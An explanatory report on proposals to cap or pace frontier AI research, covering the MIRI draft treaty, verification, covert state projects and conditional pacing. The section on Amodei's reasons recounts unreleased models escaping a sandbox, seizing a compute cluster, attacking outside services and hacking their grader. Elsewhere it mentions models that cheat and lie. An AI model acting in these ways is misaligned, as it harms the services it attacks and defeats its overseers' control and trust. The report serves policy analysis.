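# Limits on dangerous AI research, and how secret or unregulated work could undermine them

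## What a limit on AI research is, and who might evade it

A limit on AI research is a rule that bans, licenses or slows work that would make artificial intelligence more capable. It can be a national law, an agreement between states, or a condition on a company's permission to operate. Most proposals target general-purpose systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and leave most of the field alone. Supporters fear that a later version of these systems will help a small group build a biological weapon, take over AI research from people, or slip out of human control.

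A limit on AI research needs a threshold at which it starts to apply. A capability threshold is based on what AI can do, such as automate AI research. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used. Compute thresholds have a practical advantage because a government can count computation in advance, while nobody can reliably predict what a system will be able to do before it exists.

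### Computation, algorithms and data

Current AI models are huge collections of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training is the process that sets them. A computer works through text, code or practice problems, compares the model's output with the wanted result, and adjusts the weights slightly, over and over. Using the finished model, to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines training as anything that optimises a model's parameters, which covers later tuning as well as the first long run. The paper is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley whose staff argue for a halt. Much of the detailed work on research limits comes from the same few people.

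The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP. The largest known run produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases on AI development. The Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of the mid-2020s, is rated at 989 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one H100 would need about 16,000 years for a run of that size, and 100,000 of them would need two months. In practice the run would take rather longer, because no cluster works at its rated speed throughout.

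Chips differ in performance, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. For example, Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users*, 2026). Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) is that OpenAI used a total of about 1.7 million at the end of 2025 for research, training and customers.

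More computation lets a developer train a larger model on more data, and the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The second input is data, whose quality matters as well as its quantity. Training sets have grown by a factor of 2.5 a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The third input is algorithms, the methods by which a model learns.

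Algorithmic progress means reaching the same capability with less computation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training computation as GPT-3, released in 2020, yet it does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives this example and notes that the measurements are poor. Its best guess is that the computation needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Scher and colleagues use a threefold annual fall. Much of the measured gain may come from better data, which would make "algorithmic" a slightly misleading word for it.

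These inputs multiply. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that each year computation per dollar improves 1.5 times, spending on hardware grows 2.5 times, and algorithms improve threefold. Together, these gains increase "effective compute" 11.25 times a year, or roughly tenfold. A cap on the size of training runs stops the first two factors from making runs any larger, but it does not directly limit improvements in algorithms.

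Suppose a law forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the figure in the MIRI draft, but does not restrict research. Training Grok 4 took 500 times as much compute. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer could legally match Grok 4's effective compute in a little under six years. If they improve tenfold a year, it would take less than three.

That calculation assumes progress would continue at its old pace under the cap, which is doubtful. Some methods help more at larger scale. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI discusses, the efficiency advantage of the transformer (the design behind today's language models) over an older design was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. A cap would prevent some of those gains, but probably not most of them. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind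 two leading models and estimated that a ceiling of eight H100s could still have allowed half of them. So a limit meant to last has to cover research as well as hardware. A ban on new algorithms alone would not be enough either, because developers could still build bigger clusters.

Automated AI research is AI research and development that AI systems carry out largely or wholly by themselves. Companies have not fully achieved this, but one measure of their progress is how much OpenAI's researchers spend on coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported in October 2026 that this spending, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently doubled about every month. A year at that rate would multiply it about four thousand times, so the trend can't last long. Automation could make limits on research harder to enforce, because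 most ways of monitoring researchers are designed for people.

Superintelligence is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody knows what scale of training would produce it, so no FLOP figure corresponds to it. Scher and colleagues instead offer a test of ability, which is whether the AI could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An inspector couldn't apply this test in advance, so their draft presumes that anyone who breaks its limits without authorisation is trying to build a superintelligence.

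### Models, training runs and research

A limit can act on a trained model, on a training run, or on research itself, and these are very different things to control.

The training run is the most conspicuous part of AI development. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train. Chips in those numbers need buildings, power and suppliers. Once trained, the same model can run on only a few chips. Controlling a model after training is therefore a much larger job than controlling it before, since a government would have to watch every small cluster able to run it.

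A trained model is also just a file. The weights of the leading open models, which anyone can download, take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Barnett argues that a developer who had deleted every copy of a dangerous model could not prove it to a rival state. Ordinary training spreads copies of the weights across many chips and saves further copies along the way, and any of these might have leaked before inspectors arrived. This is the main reason advocates of strict limits want to stop the training run, not just secure the finished model.

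Research is harder to pin down than either. It consists of ideas, code, small experiments and the know-how of perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide at the level that matters. Work under a limit is usually called restricted research, which includes banned research, which nobody may do, and controlled research, which people may do under monitoring. It can include work that doesn't make any model smarter. For example, better methods of distributed training would let many small clusters act as one large one, so a developer could hide a big training run among sites too small for anyone to inspect.

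### Covert and unregulated research

Both covert and unregulated research can continue despite a limit. Research is covert if, for example, a government signs an agreement to stop but continues in a classified military data centre. Unregulated research breaks no rule because the limit doesn't apply to it. For example, a company in a country that never signed the agreement can do the same experiments openly and publish the results.

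Besides geographic gaps, a rule may have exemptions for small projects, military projects, or companies below a certain revenue. The MIRI draft lets runs under 10^22 FLOP go ahead without approval, and sixteen H100s at their rated speed could finish a run of that size in about a week. A rule that applied only to the best-known developers would also miss much of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's median estimates for five leading American developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, had passed 15 million. Most of the remaining capacity is presumably not used for anything alarming, but such a rule would not cover it.

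Covert and unregulated work need different remedies. A government needs to detect covert work. Detection achieves little against unregulated work, which may be done openly, so the remedy there is to widen the rule or put pressure on those outside it.

### Who might break a limit

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, has three kinds of violator in mind.

The most formidable potential evader is a state with a secret project, a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. It is good at security, it may have data centres that nobody else knows about, and inspectors may not know that there is anything to look for. Concealing a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents is difficult, but *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) does not rule it out. That possibility matters because such a site, though one-fifteenth the size of Colossus 2, could repeat a training run of Grok 4's size in months.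 The state might also struggle to recruit staff without anyone noticing, as Barnett suggests, because so few people can advance the frontier. Automated AI research would remove much of that difficulty.

A secret project could also test ideas at a small hidden site, then do the heavy training on large clusters that inspectors monitor. Scher thinks it might get caught at the second stage, because a review of the training code could reveal undeclared methods.

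Established developers might also evade a limit; Scher's examples are OpenAI, DeepSeek and Prime Intellect. They have nearly all the expertise, staff and computing power a violator could want, but the authorities know who they are and can put auditors in their offices. Scher also describes them as generally law-abiding. However, their permitted work may be very close to the banned kind, so a company could break the rules by accident or by interpreting them loosely.

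Rogue academics and poorly funded researchers may have strong ideological motives, and they are very hard to detect. Eight H100 chips are more than an ordinary consumer owns, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. However, these researchers lack the computation to check whether ideas that work in small experiments still work in large ones, and many don't. Scher expects them to make progress slowly, or through some wholly new approach to AI, "if at all". The new approach is the worrying possibility because it might need few chips from start to finish.

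### The central problem

A limit slows the people who obey it, so others who carry on in secret or beyond its reach may catch up with them or pass them. The most capable AI would then belong to whoever was least willing to accept restraint. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company drew level, and that a pause by the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere would last perhaps a couple of years. These are rough 2025 estimates of the time to reach the existing frontier, not superintelligence. The risk of falling behind gives a state that suspects its rival of cheating a reason to cheat first, even if the rival is honest. Verification is therefore important. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) define it as processes or tools that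 give one party more confidence that another is following the rules. They consider well-resourced states the main threat to any such agreement.

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do. Some think governments should ban research above a set line by treaty and verify the ban as strictly as they can. Others would let companies continue on conditions, chiefly that they allow inspections. For example, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* would have inspectors work beside the staff of laboratories and data centres and question them freely about their projects. A third group thinks research should remain unrestricted.

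The choice between them depends on five disputed questions. Can anyone define a limit that matches the danger, when what is easy to measure is only a proxy for it? How few chips does dangerous research need? Could governments find a secret project? Do disclosures by developers and states reveal what matters? If some people evade a limit, does it still reduce the danger, or does it mostly give them the lead?

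## The case for banning research above a set line by treaty

Supporters of a ban point out that engineers don't write the rules behind a model's behaviour, and that nobody can read its goals from its weights or edit the weights to give it better ones. Alignment is the problem of making an AI pursue what its makers intend. Scher and colleagues believe that developers are not on track to solve it before somebody builds a superintelligence. They note that developers haven't solved much easier problems. Users can still get models to give answers that the companies tried to block, and models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie to users.

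A programming assistant that cheats is a nuisance, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals might wipe out humanity, either deliberately, to stop people building a rival, or as a side effect of something else it was doing. People would then have no chance to correct the mistake. Scher and colleagues argue that a ban is justified even if this outcome is unlikely. They assume a 10% chance of extinction, which is roughly what many experts expect, and argue that governments refuse far smaller risks in nuclear power. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at everything. The survey measures opinion, and the failures of today's models show that alignment is unfinished but don't show that it ends in extinction. Still, anyone who rejects the argument has to think either that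 the risk is very small or that a ban wouldn't reduce it.

Scher and colleagues reject licensing as a substitute for a ban because regulators, like developers, don't know how to align a superintelligence, so an inspector would have no standard to apply. OpenAI and Anthropic have both pursued a plan to have AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues distrust this plan too, because a system capable enough to solve the problem may already be dangerous, and a weaker one may fail to solve it.

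The non-profit ControlAI campaigns for the same ban. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that security institutions everywhere assume that people control the most dangerous weapons. That assumption would fail with a superintelligence, which would pursue its own objectives. Miotti also argues that even if a scientist solved alignment tomorrow, another company or country could still build a superintelligence without the solution, and only a rule that binds everyone could address that risk.

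Miotti also thinks time is short. Advanced chips come almost entirely from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and large data centres use as much power as small cities. This makes a ban enforceable today. Within a few years, better algorithms and chips could shrink the necessary equipment until nobody can monitor it. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti urges governments not to wait for another warning.

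Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, wants a narrower prohibition. *How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that governments must prohibit a runaway to superintelligence. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at human level across all cognitive tasks.) Powerful general systems already exist and raise endless grey areas, so governments must manage them through strong institutions. The prohibition has to be international, because a developer can avoid a local one by moving, and its terms should be as clearly defined as possible.

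Aguirre would limit computation because software crosses borders easily, while AI chips are scarce and hard to make, like enriched uranium, and anyone with access can count them. Aguirre (2023) called for hard national and international caps on the computation used to train and run AI, with security features in the hardware to verify them. A chip could report its location, connect only to approved chips, or stop after a set amount of work until an authority renewed its licence. In September 2026, world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI advances. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the calls but said that the urgency required practical solutions.

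### The draft agreement

The most detailed practical solution so far is the draft by Scher and colleagues. It centers on the United States and China, which lead AI development. The two countries form an Executive Council, which other states could join later, and it acts only when its members agree. A technical body under the Council reviews training runs and keeps the detailed rules up to date, and any Council member can veto that body's decisions.

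The rules for training depend on the size of the run. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must first submit all its training code and data, with an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing, so an American company would have to open its code to Chinese officials, who could refuse permission. Inspectors may not carry data away, but Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. Training above 10^24 FLOP is illegal, though the technical body can grant exceptions for things like medical systems, self-driving cars and safety tests.

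A stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP, and many of them are free to download. Governments cannot recall the downloadable models, but they can try to stop people from making large changes to them.

A line at 10^24 FLOP is a little below DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and was near the state of the art in August 2025. Models of that size didn't look dangerous, and setting the line lower leaves some room for algorithms to improve. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses.

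The treaty would also require every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared site that inspectors can enter. At realistic speeds, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a banned run on a small cluster would be impractical. Owners couldn't avoid the rule by splitting a cluster on paper, because chips count together if they are in the same place, have a fast enough connection between them, or work on one job over a network. Three standard servers with eight H100s each, in one building, would exceed the limit. MIRI's *Summary* compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university lab, so the rule would affect some academics but not hobbyists.

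Owners keep their chips and can still use them for permitted work. ChatGPT could stay in service as it is, but OpenAI couldn't train a more capable successor. The halt has no end date. Scher and colleagues would consider lifting it once alignment researchers have a record of success over many years, which they think could take decades.

Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical path to the treaty in stages, and don't expect governments to sign it all at once. The United States and China begin with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. Each country also starts tracking its own chips. Later, the two countries exchange confidential annual reports about their most powerful systems and warn each other before large training runs. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only after these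 steps, and the full treaty follows. This path is slow, which conflicts with the rest of the argument. If algorithms improve threefold a year, then after four years of confidence-building a 10^24 FLOP run would achieve what takes about 80 times as much compute today.

Once the treaty is in force, the timetable for chips is much faster. Inspectors start with sites of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, reach those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Most of the world's AI chips are in relatively few places, so most would be monitored almost immediately. The remaining clusters, down to 16 H100-equivalents, take two years, but the treaty text gives states only 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above 16. Two years looks more realistic, because small clusters are the hardest to find.

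### What counts as restricted research

Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they reluctantly propose it because they think a limit on chips alone would not last. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three to give the same assurance. An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, according to MIRI, so by the fifth year the limit would have to cover ordinary PCs. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

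Average rates of progress also don't show sudden jumps. By one estimate, the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. If the computation needed fell gradually, inspectors would at least have warning that their limits were becoming less effective, but a completely different approach to AI that needed few chips from the start could make those limits useless.

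Article VIII of the draft restricts work on training methods for general-purpose AI if the work would significantly advance AI towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computation needed to get there. It permits research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate models or robots for a specific task, as long as the work doesn't advance general abilities.

The article also restricts research that would make the draft treaty harder to verify, including distributed training, advances in making AI chips, and the design of faster or more efficient chips. Inspection works because AI chips are few, traceable and conspicuous. Distributed training would let a developer work without conspicuous sites. New ways of making chips could let a state produce them outside the supply chain that inspectors watch. More efficient chips need less electricity for the same work, so a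 data centre full of them would be easier to hide.

Restricting the design of faster AI chips is hard to reconcile with the hope of Scher and colleagues that the restrictions will do negligible damage outside AI. Designing these chips is Nvidia's main business, and the company would need permission for each new generation or would have to stop.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has the same overall purpose but is broader. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Its article on *Restricted Research* covers any gain in the capability of frontier models or in the efficiency of developing, deploying or using AI, as well as all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. A method that only made a chatbot cheaper to run would therefore be restricted. The November draft would not restrict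 such work, but it requires somebody to judge whether an improvement will be "significant" or "dramatic" before anyone has tried it.

### Who decides, and who checks

A state that allows controlled research must open it to international review. A ban on research also covers helping with it, which includes funding, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing and supplying chips. The list is long because a project can span several countries. A company in one country might hire a researcher in a second who operates chips in a third, and each state has to stop its own part.

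The treaty leaves it to a Research Controls division within the technical body to decide which topics are controlled and which are banned. The division, which has a representative from every member state, answers researchers' questions, interprets the categories and can change them. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can move the boundary immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it.

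The United States and China can each block any lasting change to the treaty's rules. Scher and colleagues see this need for consensus as protection against pressure to relax the rules, but it also makes tightening them harder. They expect some algorithmic progress to continue despite the ban, so the limits would need tightening. If either country wanted a weaker treaty, it could get one by refusing to agree to any changes.

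Under Article IX, each state needs an agency that keeps track of who works near the boundary, tells them where it is, punishes those who cross it and provides a secure way to report accidental discoveries. Suppose a hospital team finds a way to train its diagnostic model on a tenth of the usual data. The project is legal because it is medical, but the method might work just as well on a general language model, so the team would have to report it and otherwise keep it secret.

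The United States and China could check on each other by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors inside former AI laboratories. *Research Restriction Verification*, the matching article on the book's website, also includes tracking researchers' whereabouts. The number of people involved is manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical. In a post answering objections to the treaty, a member of MIRI's technical governance team gives a gut estimate that if the top 500 researchers stopped, algorithms would improve at about a third of the present rate. Even if that is right, algorithms would still improve a lot over a halt that lasts decades.

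The same post from MIRI concedes that the team doesn't yet have a good, specific definition of restricted research or a settled way to verify that it has stopped. This is a serious gap because, while an inspector can calculate the size of a training run, a researcher deciding whether to start a project would have only a vague description of what is restricted.

### Stricter and looser lines

Other proposals put the line much higher. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" that would cut off the computation for any training run above a threshold. It doesn't set its own number, but gives 10^25 FLOP as a typical first ceiling in regulatory proposals. About 30 models had passed that level by 2025. A worked example in an appendix to Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human* caps training at 10^27 FLOP. The essay's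 oversight and licensing plan would also require companies in the United States to register runs above 10^25 FLOP.

| Proposal | Training limit | Oversight begins | Position of Grok 4 (about 5 × 10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 500 times the limit |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Not fixed; 10^25 FLOP as an example | Not fixed | 50 times the example |
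| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Half the limit |

The strictest and loosest limits are a thousandfold apart, which is a little over six years of algorithmic progress at a threefold annual rate.

The proposed limits differ largely because the two sides would allow different levels of AI. Aguirre would allow powerful general AI under firm management, so a limit just above the largest known training run makes sense. Scher and colleagues want to stop before AGI, because a system at that level could automate AI research and produce a superintelligence before anyone could react. They also worry more about setting the limit in the wrong place. A limit that is too low would rule out some useful products, but they think one that is too high could be catastrophic, so they want a wide margin.

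Scher and colleagues try to stop research into better algorithms, whereas Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel lower the computation threshold as methods improve. The panel would run broad tests of ability and lower the threshold when a model reached a known score with less computation than before. This avoids policing ideas, but the panel can act only after somebody has shown that the better method works. If a method brings a large jump, the dangerous model may already exist by then.

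Aguirre's Keep The Future Human is stricter in one respect, because it also limits how fast anyone may run a model. The cap is 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at their rated speed. Scher and colleagues at MIRI mostly don't restrict the use of existing models. They judged in August 2025 that those models didn't seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. That judgement now looks wrong, because OpenAI's researchers have since taken up coding agents so quickly that a limit on training alone leaves out a growing part of AI research. Scher's team had warned that this shift would make verification harder, and gave it as a main reason to act early.

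*A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's 2024 plan, would prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems and require licences for large models. It aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. One reader objected that the prohibition was either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. ControlAI's team answered that it would apply only to "found systems", those produced by mathematical optimisation instead of human programming, and that most software would be unaffected. But another reader pointed out that nearly all useful AI today, including ChatGPT, is produced by optimisation, so the prohibition would be as broad as it first appeared.

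Legislators have started on national bans, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and Britain. More than 70 British MPs and peers backed Alex Sobel's bill, but the government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that AI already in use has the traits that Senator Sanders's American bill would ban, by its sponsors' own account. Bans based on descriptions of ability are open to this kind of dispute, which is one reason treaty drafters prefer to count FLOP.

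### Would signatories cheat?

The most common objection to the treaty is that a government, usually China's, would sign it and carry on in secret. The MIRI post replies that the treaty's design assumes distrust. The United States and China would each use their own intelligence services, as well as the joint body, to verify the other's compliance. Inspectors would follow chips from the factory to declared sites. Testing new methods secretly on those chips would also be harder, because runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, and unfamiliar code would be evidence of restricted research.

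The author still expects some chips to stay hidden, and guesses that they would amount to between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. By comparison, the treaty limits private clusters to 16. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day, and 500,000 could repeat Grok 4's training in under two weeks at their rated speed. The estimate is for the whole world, and the hidden chips would presumably be spread among many owners, few of whom could bring them together unnoticed. Chips also wear out, so the hidden stock should shrink, although the author knows of no good estimate of how quickly. But if one state held even a tenth of the upper figure, the limit on training would not constrain it much. The treaty would then depend on the research ban, informers, and the threat of sanctions or force.

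Short-notice inspections are supposed to be another safeguard, but the draft by Scher and colleagues requires the Executive Council to approve them by consensus. The council at first consists of China and the United States, the two countries most likely to suspect each other. Read literally, the draft lets either country veto an inspection on its own territory. The accuser would then have only its own intelligence to rely on and would face a diplomatic crisis.

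The MIRI author's broader answer is that leaders who believed a superintelligence would kill everyone, themselves included, would accept intrusive inspections and would gain nothing by cheating. This is persuasive for leaders who hold that belief. However, a government might sign under pressure while privately thinking the danger exaggerated. Such a government would see a chance to get ahead while its rivals stood still, and it is the kind the treaty most needs to restrain.

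Countries that never sign are a separate problem. In a second post, MIRI says the duty not to assist banned research would still apply to people abroad, so a researcher who moved to a country outside the treaty could face arrest. Members would offer those countries supervised access to chips if they joined, and would sell them none otherwise. One commenter on the first post asked what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from hiring researchers and buying up chips. The reply said that members would crack down on smuggling and that few people have the necessary skills, but called the problem non-trivial.

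If nobody did frontier research openly for ten years, nobody would know what a secret project could have achieved in that time. Some critics suggest that an international team should find out by running a supervised "shadow" project with only as many chips as a cheat might have. The first MIRI post is ambivalent about this idea, because it resembles ordinary security testing but would also mean doing the dangerous research to learn how dangerous it is. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a hidden project against the risk of ending the treaty and building a superintelligence themselves.

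### Regulators in China

ControlAI's proposals rely on a kind of regulator that China doesn't have, and more inspectors wouldn't fix this weakness. *A Narrow Path* gives much of the daily enforcement to national regulators with real independence from politicians, and a ControlAI policy brief also calls for independent national regulators to license developers. China's agencies answer to ministries led by the Communist Party, and they enforce rules in campaigns that follow the Party's priorities. If the Party wanted an AI company to succeed, the regulator could hardly revoke the company's licence.

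Local governments can make enforcement harder. During China's clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect local industry. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspection teams. Provinces and cities now compete for AI companies and data centres, so they would have similar reasons to help a favoured company get past an audit.

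China could still keep a treaty. International inspectors already visit its civil nuclear plants, working with Chinese agencies that are not independent either. That arrangement depends on the agencies being competent and on outsiders being able to check their work. Scher and colleagues follow this model more closely than ControlAI does, since American inspectors would be present at Chinese sites and would have to approve each large run themselves.

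The treaty's articles on research are more vulnerable to evasion. Article IX leaves each state's own agency to find and punish researchers who break the rules, with foreign auditors only in selected organisations. The agency might deal firmly with a private company, but it would be no check on a project that the state itself had ordered. Even an independent civilian regulator in the United States would have little chance of stopping a classified military programme.

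## The case for conditional limits on companies open to inspection

Many people who build AI share the fear of automated AI research but don't want to ban it. They would let research continue, slow it if a predefined danger appears, and place outsiders inside the companies to confirm that it has slowed. Compared with the treaty ban, this approach keeps more of AI's benefits and requires less from governments at the start. It also lets companies get much closer to the danger before anything stops them.

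In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, signed an open letter to ask the United States government to back international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't say when anyone should use those tools to slow development, and the letter didn't bind them or their employers.

The letter's signatories claimed that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that an option to pace is a good response. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, noted that the letter contained no specific justification for any of these claims and examined each in a report for policymakers.

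IFP found support for the claim about automation. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that full automation will arrive by 2028. In one test, Anthropic's models and two human researchers each had about a week to work on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, and the researchers improved it by 23%. It was less clear whether automation was speeding up progress overall, because Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August. But in November, the non-profit evaluator METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as in the previous year, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

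The evidence on risk is weaker, as IFP acknowledges. IFP worries that attackers could gain new abilities before anyone has built defences, that models could improve faster than companies' methods of controlling them, and that one company could keep far better models for itself than anyone else has. Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, brought a marked jump in hacking ability. In IFP's most worrying scenario, jumps of that size come every week or every day.

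### How an if-then limit would work

IFP calls the word "pacing" vague and proposes a conditional version. The government would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. It would intervene only if a company crossed a threshold, by giving the company incentives to move staff and chips out of that activity. The company could use them instead to serve customers, build applications, or do research that makes further automation safer, including work on defences for the rest of society.

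Suppose the government decides that the danger begins when AI agents choose, run and judge their own training experiments with nobody reviewing the results. A company that reached this point would move most of its chips off those experiments. It might use those chips to answer customers' questions, or to have the same agents look for security holes in hospital software. IFP thinks capabilities could still improve much faster under such a rule than they do today.

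A conditional rule has a political advantage because people can support it without agreeing on how fast AI will improve. If the sceptics are right, no company crosses the threshold and the rule imposes very little burden. But IFP doesn't specify any thresholds, which activities to cover, where the freed resources should go, or how long policymakers have to decide.

Most of its 23 recommendations are preparations. For example, Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, at least $84 million a year, and require companies to report incidents and protect whistleblowers. The centre and the industry would jointly develop verification tools and build a data centre whose use outsiders could fully check.

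Those tools matter because a company can reverse the reallocation very quickly. Chips that serve customers in the morning can run research agents in the afternoon. Because both jobs are inference, they may look alike from outside the building. Inspectors therefore need to be on site all the time to check that the company is keeping its promise to use its computers for something else, which is harder than inspecting a closed factory.

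### Amodei's reasons for slowing down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the most prominent case for pacing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models, which then help to build the next ones. He wrote that this had made AI advance drastically faster since about the summer, and that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

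The other reason was a July incident at OpenAI. Multiple copies of unreleased models worked together to break out of a sandbox, a closed testing environment. They took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had asked them to attack these targets, which had nothing to do with their task. By Amodei's account, agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the group tried to hack the "grader" that scored its performance.

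Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears that in six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That forecast is an extrapolation, but the incident is solid evidence that AI agents can organise an attack nobody wanted and that a leading company can fail to contain them. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have since reported similar but milder cases.

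The models in the incident were unreleased, so a law that required safety checks only before public release would have come too late. A secret project would run the same risk, and nobody would be obliged to report it.

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when people first called for one, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weaker models of the time. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study this behaviour directly. Amodei believes that even one or two extra years of alignment work before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

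The September plan has three steps. First, every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access much like an employee's. There is a precedent in banking, where some regulators place supervisors inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Third, democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the one it could take alone, and has since admitted evaluators from METR and other organisations.

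### Why Amodei rejects a full halt

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, which leaves the company to judge when to stop.

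The benefits of AI are a reason not to halt for longer than necessary. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If that is right, many people could die during a halt of decades from diseases that AI would have helped cure. The point about authoritarian states is a strong argument against democracies halting alone, but a much weaker one against a treaty that puts inspectors in China, unless such a treaty is impossible to enforce.

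The main disagreement is therefore about whether companies can build a superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues at MIRI think nobody knows how. Amodei thinks that careful training, good methods for seeing what a model is doing, and a willingness to hold it back can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei mostly asserts this. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown, even if AI systems help with the safety research.

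### What companies have promised

On 29 September, between Amodei's two essays, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia attended the White House meeting. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was considering whether to make the framework binding.

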